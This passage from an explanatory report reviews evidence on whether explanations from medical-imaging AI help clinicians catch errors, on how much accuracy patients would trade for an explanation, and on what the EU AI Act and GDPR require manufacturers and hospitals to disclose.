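| | AI answer only | AI answer and explanation |
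|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding explanations recovered only about 2 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the drop came from clinicians diagnosing illnesses the patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the explanations obvious and had expected people to notice the bias.

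This is strong evidence against using heat maps as a safeguard, since these maps did point to the fault. However, the participants were not radiologists and were answering a web survey. Some may have thought a highlighted bone was an imprecise attempt to highlight the lung. Training might also help, since a warning about shortcuts helped some people in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment.

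### Boxes, example images and quick agreement

Drew Prinster and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment published in 2024. Their participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays, looking at the image first and then at advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right for six of the X-rays and wrong for two.

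One group of doctors saw local explanations, boxes drawn around the important part of the X-ray. The other group saw what the researchers called global explanations, which showed the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. These resemble the output of a prototype network more than a description of how a model behaves across all cases.

| Advice | Doctors' accuracy with boxes | Doctors' accuracy with example images |
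|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Doctors shown boxes did 7.5 points better when the advice was correct and 2.5 points worse when it was wrong, though the second difference could easily be chance. Treating every reading as independent gives rough 95% intervals of 4 to 11 points for the first difference and −11 to 6 for the second. The experiment included too few cases of wrong advice to show whether boxes make doctors more likely to accept errors.

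The doctors spent about 19 seconds considering advice with boxes and 23 seconds on advice with example images. They also accepted the advice more quickly when it came with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues call this "simple trust" and treat it as reliance without checking. The doctors rated the two kinds of advice as about equally useful, so they may not have noticed the effect.

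Two of the eight X-rays showed a pneumothorax. Doctors who received correct advice about these images diagnosed it in 297 of 313 readings (95%). Doctors who were told the image showed pneumonia diagnosed the pneumothorax in 26 of 115 (23%). A gap this large is alarming, although nobody knows how many would have found the pneumothorax unaided, because the doctors gave no diagnosis before seeing the advice.

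The experiment can't show that either kind of explanation is better than none, because every doctor saw one kind or the other. The explanations also didn't come from a model. Radiologists drew the boxes and picked the examples to imitate a good system, so the explanations were plausible by design, but there was no model whose reasoning they could faithfully represent.

### Dermatologists' accuracy and trust

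*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) used all three conditions, in a fixed order. The 116 clinicians in the study classified images of skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles. The model was interpretable by design. It looked for named features, such as black dots at the lesion's edge, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two features that suggest melanoma. The explanation listed the features and outlined them on the image.

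The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a person gets right. It was 66.2% without AI (95% interval 63.8–68.7%), 72.3% with the AI's answer (70.2–74.3%) and 73.2% with both the answer and explanations (71.0–75.3%). The increase from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

Explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% (9–16%) and their trust in the AI by 18% (14–22%). The clinicians agreed with 63.0% of the AI's wrong answers without explanations and 67.9% with them. This rise of 4.8 points (interval −1.2 to 10.9) is in the same direction as in the worked example, but it could be due to chance.

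More trust is useful only when the model's answers deserve it. In this study, the clinicians' average trust score was 6.95 when the model was confident and 6.96 when it was unsure, even though the explained version showed them which was which. Reviews that count studies in which trust rose therefore provide little evidence about safety. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* found that explanations clearly increased trust in four of seven imaging studies, had limited or no effect in two, and gave no clear result in one.

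The same group then simplified the task. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each while software tracked their eyes. They no longer had to rate their trust or confidence, and they saw only the feature the model detected with the highest confidence. Balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% with the AI's answer to 82.7% with the explanation. But everyone saw the explanations on a second viewing of the images, so some of the gain may come from looking at them twice. The researchers think this is unlikely, because other studies found that doctors remember medical images poorly.

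The eye-tracking data are some evidence that the dermatologists were not simply copying the AI. With explanations on screen, their eyes settled on an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed with the AI and 16.7 when they agreed. When the AI was wrong, however, explanations did not significantly change how they looked at the image.

### Written reasons and citations

Language models can give written reasons for a diagnosis, which a doctor can compare with the image. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 CT or MRI cases. They randomly assigned each radiologist to receive no AI help, a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

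Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best, beating the group without AI by 12.2 points (5.3–19.2) and the group that saw only the diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3–14.2). Part of the second difference came from better advice rather than from the explanation, because GPT-4 made more correct diagnoses when asked to reason step by step (80% against 75%).

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they kept only cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the bare-diagnosis group 89.6%, which was not a significant difference. This comparison dropped the cases where the AI's help mattered most. In a second analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was correct, the odds of a right diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning (1.1–2.5). The benefit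 is probably real but smaller than 7 points.

The step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when the explanation was also wrong, and 30.6% of the time when there was no explanation. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. This is surprising, because doctors make such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. But a few unusual cases could have produced this pattern, since GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in seven when it made a list.

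Another way to support an answer is to cite medical literature. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered written dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether the sources supported the model's answer, and the table shows how their behaviour varied with that judgement.

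| | No source seemed to support the answer | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

Physicians accepted more good advice and much more bad advice when sources appeared to support it, a more extreme version of the pattern in the worked example. But the researchers didn't assign that support at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably, so we can't tell from the table how much the sources changed their minds.

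### Why the results differ

Two further experiments compared an AI's answer with and without a visual explanation. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations had higher balanced accuracy. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the difference must have come from fewer false alarms. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes the other experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs with and without heat maps.

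| Experiment | AI answer only | With explanation | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons, heat map | 87.7% | 88.5% | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Dermatology, 2024, named features | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.9 (−1.0 to 2.8) |
| Dermatology, 2025, surest feature only | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 (0.6 to 5.0) |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | 79.1% | 83.8% | 4.7 (1.1 to 8.3) |

The intervals for the two dermatology studies are estimated from their P values. The studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Only one found a significant gain, but the intervals overlap a good deal, and the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

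Some of the remaining variation probably comes from the type of explanation, since a doctor can check a named feature or a written reason more easily than a patch of colour. Interviews in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that judges how far a cancer has spread, also support this. One format let radiologists verify individual lesions, and their confidence fell when it revealed the AI's errors. They most trusted the format closest to their own reasoning, but it took more mental effort.

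Expertise also affected who benefited from explanations, though not consistently. In the 2024 dermatology study, people with the most experience of examining magnified skin images gained most, while the 2025 study found no relationship between years in the job and benefit from explanations. Prinster and colleagues found that boxes helped radiologists only when the AI's reported confidence was low, and helped the other doctors only when it was high.

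The results also depend on how often the AI is wrong, as the worked example shows. Jabbour's clinicians made more accurate diagnoses with standard models and less accurate ones with biased models, and explanations made a small difference in both cases. If an experiment uses a very accurate model, any explanation that makes doctors more likely to follow the model will tend to look helpful.

Meta-analysis, which pools many studies, has not settled whether explanations help. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which adds new studies automatically and covers many fields besides medicine, found that people improved more with AI when it provided an explanation, but the studies it compares differ in other ways that could account for this. It also found that people working with AI generally did not outperform whichever of the two did better alone. In medical imaging, the evidence is also of poor quality. *Which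 explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

In nearly all of these experiments, doctors judged selected cases on a computer, with no patient waiting and no consequences. Half of the lesions in the 2025 dermatology study were melanomas, whereas most lesions in a clinic are harmless. A doctor who expects frequent disease and frequent AI errors may be more alert than one on an ordinary shift.

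### Whether the doctor catches the mistakes

Hospitals and regulators often rely on doctors to catch a model's errors, and some legal duties of human oversight rest on the same idea. Reader studies suggest that even specialists do this unreliably. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Inexperienced readers correctly rated 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

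Doctors can also give an AI's advice too little weight, as 227 radiologists did in an experiment cited in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026). The paper's own study covered 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing AI. When the software detected a clot, it showed an alert with a heat map over the suspicious region.

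The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or stopped checking so carefully, and the rejection rate alone can't show which. Death rates barely changed, which is reassuring, but a modest increase in false diagnoses might not affect them. Every alert came with a heat map, so the study can't show whether the maps contributed to the change.

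Radiologists who hovered their cursor over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with the software most often, in 91% of the cases where it reported a clot. Agreement was 81% among both those who rarely hovered and those who hovered most. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely hovered were bypassing the software, while those who hovered most were examining its claims. A hospital that counted only rejections could not tell these two groups apart.

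In these experiments, some groups of doctors caught only about a fifth of the AI's errors, while others caught more than two-thirds, and explanations did not reliably raise that share. A manufacturer that counts on doctors to catch errors should therefore measure how many they catch, using its own explanations and the kinds of mistakes its model actually makes. The classifier in the worked example is wrong for 40% of patients with chest drains. If doctors caught half of those errors, at least 200 of every 1,000 such patients would still get the wrong diagnosis.

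## Citizens' juries and surveys of patients and the public

When a doctor misses the software's mistake, a patient bears the consequences. Researchers have therefore asked patients and the public whether they would give up some accuracy to get an explanation. In some studies most people would, and in others most would not. Much of this conflict seems to come from differences in how the researchers asked the question.

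A survey records people's first reactions and lets them say they want accuracy, explanations and a human doctor all at once. A choice experiment, also called a conjoint survey, makes people choose between combinations of features, such as an accurate system without explanations and a less accurate one with them. Researchers use many such choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. In a citizens' jury, a small group that resembles the population hears experts, questions them and debates for days before voting. Its verdict is better informed, but it comes from a few dozen people and depends on what the organisers told them.

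### Two juries in England

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two juries of 18 people, which met for five days in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. One expert witness argued for accuracy and another for explanations, and others gave neutral accounts. The jurors then considered four uses of AI:

- diagnosing strokes from brain scans, symptoms and medical history;
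- choosing patients for kidney transplants by their risk of rejecting the organ;
- shortlisting job applicants;
- choosing minor offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of court.

For each use, they chose between three imaginary systems. System A followed rules written by experts and could explain its decisions fully, but was right only 75% of the time. System B was right 85% of the time, the same as a human expert, and could show which factors mattered but not how. System C, a deep neural network, was right 95% of the time but gave no explanation.

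| Votes (36 jurors) | A: 75%, full explanation | B: 85%, partial explanation | C: 95%, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors thought that stroke patients needed a fast, correct diagnosis and that an explanation could wait. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you have won. A rejected job applicant, however, could use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender could use one to change their behavior or challenge a biased decision. Some jurors still worried about opaque medical systems. They asked who would be responsible for a fatal mistake, and one predicted that doctors would sometimes follow the machine when it was wrong.

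These votes are good evidence that there is a limit to how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. But the loss in this case was very large. Among 1,000 stroke patients, system A would make 250 mistakes and system C only 50. Real interpretable models, such as those for knee X-rays and breast cancer risk, have lost much less accuracy or none.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, helped commission the juries, and its report *Project explAIn* (2019) acknowledges further problems. The organisers did not tell jurors how robust the systems were, so jurors had no reason to suspect that the 95% might fall at another hospital. The questions may also have encouraged jurors to imagine themselves among the 950 patients whom system C diagnosed correctly. Some people from industry who discussed the results with the ICO doubted that jurors would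 have voted the same way if they had imagined being among the other 50.

The contrast between medical and other uses is less certain than it looks in the table, because the witnesses differed too. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a stroke charity's support worker and a patient waiting for a kidney. In the other scenarios, they heard from people who would use the software, such as recruiters, but not from anyone it had rejected.

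### A choice experiment in Denmark

*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports nearly the opposite result from 1,027 Danish adults. Each respondent made 12 choices, each time picking one or none of three hospital AI systems that differed in six features.

| Feature | Options | Weight in people's choices |
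|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | Doctor, or system | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As good as a doctor's, less good, or none | 27.3% |
| Testing for bias | Tested, or not | 14.8% |
| Performance | Equal to a doctor's, somewhat better, or significantly better | 6.6% |
| Purpose | Diagnosis, or planning treatment | 3.0% |
| Severity of disease | Less severe only, or all | 1.5% |

The weights come from scores, called utilities, that the researchers estimated for each option. A feature gets a large weight if its highest and lowest scores are far apart. For explanations, the scores ranged from 1.11 for an explanation as good as a doctor's to −0.84 for no explanation. For performance, they ranged only from 0.27 for performance significantly better than a doctor's to −0.32 for performance equal to a doctor's.

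These scores allow a rough comparison with the juries. Suppose two systems differ only in explanation and performance. One matches a doctor on both and totals 1.11 − 0.32 = 0.79. The other performs significantly better than a doctor but explains nothing, and totals −0.84 + 0.27 = −0.57. The gap is 1.36, so under the standard formula for such experiments, someone with these average scores would pick the system that matches a doctor with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.36})$, or about 80%. In the juries' stroke scenario, by contrast, 86% chose the system that explained nothing.

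### Whether the wording explains the conflict

A feature's weight depends on the range of options. If every flat in a survey costs between £900 and £920 a month, rent will hardly affect anyone's choice, even if people care about rent. No system in the Danish experiment performed worse than a doctor, because Ploug and colleagues assumed that hospitals wouldn't adopt a system that did. They accept that including such a system would probably have changed the weight of performance. In contrast, the juries' fully explained system was worse than a human expert, so choosing it meant accepting worse care.

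The Danish respondents also saw no accuracy figures. Someone who took "significantly better" to mean two more correct diagnoses in every 100 could reasonably prefer an explanation, but might give it up for 20 more.

Later results fit this account. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports a choice experiment with 3,000 US adults about software that diagnoses a rash from a photograph. The software's performance ranged from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist, and with this wider range, performance mattered most to people's choices. The experiment didn't include explanations as a feature, so it can't show how people would have weighed them against performance.

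In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, researchers told participants that more accurate systems are often harder to explain, then had them trade one off against the other. Participants prioritised accuracy. But in a dermatology survey summarised in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, explainability had a weight of 26.6% and accuracy 20.6%.

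Hearing five days of evidence may also have influenced the jurors. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improved. Most of those 23 must have later voted for the opaque system in the medical scenarios. Nobody asked the jurors to choose between the three systems at the start, so it is unknown how far the debate changed their minds. An experiment that gave some people the juries' percentages and others the Danish wording would separate the two effects.

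Based on these studies, people seem likely to give up a little accuracy for an explanation, but not a lot. My reading would be wrong if that experiment found no difference. None of the studies shows how much accuracy most people would give up.

### Patients in 43 countries

The largest survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), fits that pattern. It covered 13,806 patients, about half of them in radiology departments, at 74 hospitals in 2023. If an AI made a diagnosis, 70.2% would prefer "a high degree of accuracy" with a comprehensible decision path to "a higher accuracy" without one. The first option still offers high accuracy, so choosing it sounds like a small sacrifice.

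The share of patients who chose explainable AI was about 81% in South America, 80% in North America, 68% in Europe and 63% in Asia. The respondents were patients at participating hospitals who agreed to fill in a form, so the figures may not represent whole continents.

Sicker patients viewed medical AI in general much more negatively. Of the 199 who described their health as very poor, 56% had a negative view, compared with 7% of those in very good health. Surveys of the healthy public may therefore overstate support for these systems among the people who will need them most.

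### Who reads the scan, and whether patients want to know

Patients agree more about keeping a doctor in charge. In Busch and colleagues' survey, 72.9% wanted doctors and AI to diagnose together, with the doctor making the final decision, even if both were equally accurate. Only 4.4% wanted AI to diagnose alone. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% of 162 imaging outpatients felt strongly that doctors should be responsible for decisions involving AI.

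*Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* covers 1,534 patients who attended a breast clinic in 2024. While 61% accepted a radiologist and an AI tool reading their mammogram together, 66.9% rejected AI as the only reader. Even if AI proved more accurate, 66.1% would still want a radiologist to review the images.

Average preferences can hide sharp divisions. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, an Australian choice experiment with 802 people eligible for breast screening, found that 40% were positive about AI if it improved accuracy, 42% were strongly against it and 18% were concerned. A screening programme that followed the average preference could still deter many of the 42% from attending.

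Support for AI in breast screening also differs between countries. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* describes strong support in a Swedish study even for AI that reads mammograms by itself, but less support for this in the UK, the Netherlands and Italy. In *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, most of the women interviewed wanted radiologists to read mammograms without AI.

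Most patients also seem to want to know when a hospital uses AI. In *Patients’ views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, 84.0% of 198 imaging patients surveyed in Aachen, Germany, in 2022–2023 wanted to be told about its use in diagnosis, treatment or triage. Radiologists were more divided in *From resistance to reliance*, where 10 of 18 said patients should be informed and able to consent. Five saw no need for this if a radiologist reviews the result, and compared AI to the image processing that patients never hear about.

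### What patients understand

Patients who are told that software read their scan may still not understand the result, and they may have no doctor present to explain it. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) cites research in which patients opened 44% of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan did. Radiologists write these reports for other doctors. Morris Panner, the president of an imaging software company, told the magazine that a patient mainly wants to know, "Am I OK?" He had put a report on his own scan into a language model to find out.

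Plain-language versions can help. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 people read AI-written explanations of medical notes and got 98.1% of their answers right on 11 factual questions about them. This high score alone doesn't show how much they would have understood from the original notes. They preferred the AI-written version in 70.0% of comparisons, so people don't always prefer a text that they understand almost perfectly. The experiment used ordinary notes, and explaining how far to trust software may be harder.

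Bracic and colleagues tested how several facts that a label for medical AI could include affected respondents' choices and trust, but they did not measure comprehension. The table shows how much each fact raised the chance that a respondent would choose a visit.

| Fact about the visit | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
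| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | +7.8 |

Telling respondents that a system's training data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy patients had no clear effect on how likely they were to choose it, compared with telling them nothing about the data. They may have assumed the data were skewed even when told nothing, or they may not have realised that the system might make more mistakes on other patients. If the second explanation is right, a label should state the error rate for patients like the reader instead of leaving readers to infer it from a description of the training data.

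### Two explanations of the same finding

Suppose the hospital wants to tell the man with the chest drain about his X-ray. It could describe the mechanism:

> Software turned your X-ray into a grid of numbers and passed them through many layers of filters, adjusted using thousands of earlier X-rays. The patterns it found gave a score of 0.87 for air around your lung. A heat map suggests that the top of your left lung contributed most to the score.

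Or it could describe how reliable the software is and who is responsible:

> Software found signs that a little air remains around your left lung. In tests, it gave the wrong answer for 40 in every 100 patients who, like you, had a chest drain, and for 5 in every 100 without one. Dr Patel, a radiologist, has therefore checked your X-ray herself. She agrees that some air remains, and she is responsible for this result. Your drain will stay in until tomorrow. You can ask her any questions or ask for a second opinion.

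The first version is of little use to him. Its opening sentence would be true of almost any patient's X-ray, he may mistake 0.87 for the chance that air remains, and the heat map may not show what the model relied on. Ploug and Holm describe a similar mismatch with ultrasound. A patient may ask why a scan needed contrast dye because they want to know whether the doctor suspected cancer, and instead get a correct explanation of how the dye reflects sound.

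The second version covers the two factors that mattered most in the choice experiments, a responsible doctor and the software's performance. It also gives him grounds to contest the result. On this evidence it is clearly better than the first, but it has three weaknesses.

First, "40 in every 100" counts all the software's mistakes in patients with drains, including the pneumothoraxes it missed. He would learn more from knowing how often the software is wrong when it reports a pneumothorax in these patients, and the manufacturer should supply that figure.

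Dr Patel's check may also be less reliable than it sounds. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists were often wrong when the AI was wrong. The hospital should promise an independent check only if she looks at the X-ray before she sees the software's result.

Finally, this version gives no reason for the finding, although the Danish respondents cared a good deal about getting an explanation as good as a doctor's. Dr Patel could add, "I can see the edge of your lung about a centimetre from the chest wall." Another doctor can check this reason, although it is hers and not the software's.

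A hospital could test both versions by giving each to a random half of its patients. It should ask them whether any air remains, how often the software is wrong for people like them and who made the final decision. It should ask separately how satisfied they were, since a patient could find the first version more impressive and still be able to answer only the question about air.

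## What laws and regulators' guidance require

A hospital could give the man with the chest drain either explanation, or neither, and still comply with most of the rules on medical AI. Ordinary medical law still requires doctors to discuss a treatment's risks and alternatives. But the newer rules mostly require manufacturers to inform hospitals and regulators, and they entitle patients to much less information.

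### What a hospital must be able to interpret

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a medical device falls into this class if a notified body has to assess it before sale. Notified bodies, which governments authorise to check products, assess the vast majority of AI devices, including software that reads scans. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also applies to companies based outside the EU, so an American firm that sold the pneumothorax classifier in Germany would have the same duties as a German one.

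Article 13 concerns what the manufacturer tells the "deployer", which here means the hospital. The system must be transparent enough for the hospital to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It must come with instructions that cover, among other things:

- its intended purpose and its tested accuracy;
- known circumstances that could make it dangerous;
- its performance for particular groups of patients, "when appropriate";
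- any ability it has to provide information that helps explain its output, "where applicable".

A manufacturer whose classifier is right for only 60% of patients with chest drains would find it very hard to justify leaving that figure out.

Whether the manufacturer must also explain individual scores depends on what "interpret" means. A doctor might be able to interpret a score of 0.87 by knowing how often scores that high are right, which requires only testing, or might need to know what in the X-ray produced the score. The phrase "where applicable" supports the less demanding reading, because it implies that some high-risk systems have no way of explaining their output. Recital 72, part of the Act's introductory text, supports the stricter reading because it calls for systems whose workings deployers can understand, but recitals only guide interpretation and create no duties. The European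 Commission's *AI Act* page also acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. If Article 13 required manufacturers to explain each score, it would ban many of the products it is supposed to regulate, which lawmakers probably did not intend.

The stricter reading could also backfire, because a heat map would be the easiest way to comply with it. However, Article 13 requires the instructions to be correct, so a manufacturer that says its heat map shows what the model relied on should have tested that claim.

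Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output with the tools available, and override it. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority.

Doctors in reader studies often missed the AI's errors, so an override button and a training course might meet the wording of these articles without making oversight effective. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors oversight must catch, but it is hard to call oversight effective if nobody has measured this. Courts have not ruled on the question for medical devices because the duties have not yet started.

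### Why Article 86 misses most patients

Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to giving patients a right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers the effects adverse to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

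However, the right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Medical devices are classed as high-risk under Annex I instead, which lists product safety laws. The man with the drain therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86. Neither the European Parliament's summary of the 2026 changes to the Act nor Taylor Wessing's list of them for device makers mentions a change to that article.

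Annex III includes two uses in health care. One is deciding whether people are eligible for public services, including health services, and the other is triage of emergency patients. The second could cover some imaging software, such as a classifier that an emergency department uses to move suspected pneumothoraxes to the top of the radiologist's list. The manufacturer could argue that the software sorts images, not patients, but a patient whose image drops down the list will wait longer. A court could reasonably decide either way.

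Even a patient covered by Article 86 would learn little about the network. An explanation such as "The software flagged your X-ray, and Dr Patel examined it and decided to leave the drain in" describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it would be just as true if the model were completely opaque.

The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them also applies only to systems listed in Annex III. A hospital can therefore comply with the Act without telling a patient that software read the scan, although most patients seem to want to know. National laws may require more. One defence of this limit is that patients usually have a doctor to ask, while a rejected job applicant may never speak to anyone. The English citizens' juries made a similar distinction between medicine and recruitment.

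### The new start date

In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties for medical devices by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The aim was to have the necessary standards and support in place first, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, is dated 8 July. It came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

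The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component". A feature that only assists users or improves performance won't count as high-risk unless its failure could endanger people. This is unlikely to help the maker of the pneumothorax classifier, because the classifier is itself the medical device, but it might help the maker of a larger product with a built-in tool for arranging images on a screen. Taylor Wessing adds that the Commission can now lift particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones, but manufacturers must meet both sets until it does.

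Raposo (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". But the delay matters more for explanations than that suggests, because software already on sale when the duties begin will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. Another year of sales therefore means more products that may never have to comply with Articles 13 and 14.

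### The reform that could take devices out

The EU already regulates medical devices through the Medical Devices Regulation and a companion law for laboratory tests. In March 2026 Parliament wanted these laws to take over most of the AI Act's role for devices. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release said obligations under the Act could be "less stringent" for products that other safety laws already cover. According to the IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, the device laws would move from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. Notified bodies would then assess AI devices mainly under device law, and only selected provisions of the AI Act would apply directly.

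EU governments, represented in the Council, opposed this and won in the negotiations that ended on 7 May, which exempted industrial machinery but not medical devices. But the Commission had already proposed something similar in a separate bill in December 2025, as part of a wider reform of device law, and that bill is still going through the legislative process.

Parliament's health committee voted on the bill on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, objected the same day to exemptions from the AI Act and to fewer independent checks. On 8 December, health ministers agreed the Council's position, as Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reports. The TÜV-Verband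 warned in its *Medizinprodukte* statement that this position would also weaken safety requirements for AI. If so, the governments that kept devices under the full AI Act in May have since softened their position. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a common text before the bill can become law. If it takes effect before August 2028 with the exemptions from the AI Act intact, Articles 13 and 14 of that Act may never apply directly to software that reads scans.

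The medical device industry considers existing device law sufficient. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that a second set of requirements adds paperwork and may delay patients' access to new technology without making devices safer. The trade association wants a single assessment by the notified bodies that already specialise in medical devices. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* insists that human oversight, transparency and the AI Act's other safeguards would "remain intact" under that arrangement.

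Three legal scholars dispute this in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), which opposes Parliament's amendments in March. They point out that the AI Act's safeguards would have to be rebuilt in device law through later legislation and standards, with no guaranteed date or content. They also argue that device law isn't designed to deal with biased training data, lack of transparency or unequal results across patient groups. Device law mainly regulates manufacturers, whereas the AI Act also requires hospitals to train staff and monitor the software.

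The objection about delay would disappear if the EU copied the requirements into device law on the day the exit took effect. MedTech Europe could support that without giving up its single assessment. The objection about hospitals is harder to answer, because a notified body's checks at the factory don't show whether a ward's doctors know that the classifier is unreliable for patients with drains. Both camps have a financial interest, since MedTech Europe's members would save money and some of the TÜV-Verband's members earn fees for assessing devices.

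### Data protection and the "logic involved"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people more direct rights to information than the AI Act does. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15, a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

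The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She asked how the firm had reached that rating.

The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be. For the pneumothorax classifier, the full list of parameters would fail this test because nobody could understand it, and an unfaithful heat map should fail because it would misrepresent what the software did. Telling the patient how much the score falls without the drain would probably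 pass.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, but the Court ruled that a company can't simply refuse disclosure on that ground. It must give the material it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exempt all trade secrets from disclosure.

For a scan, the patient would normally make this request to the hospital, which may know very little about how the classifier works. The hospital would need the manufacturer's help to rerun the image or describe the model. A hospital that might face such requests should therefore require this help in its purchase contract.

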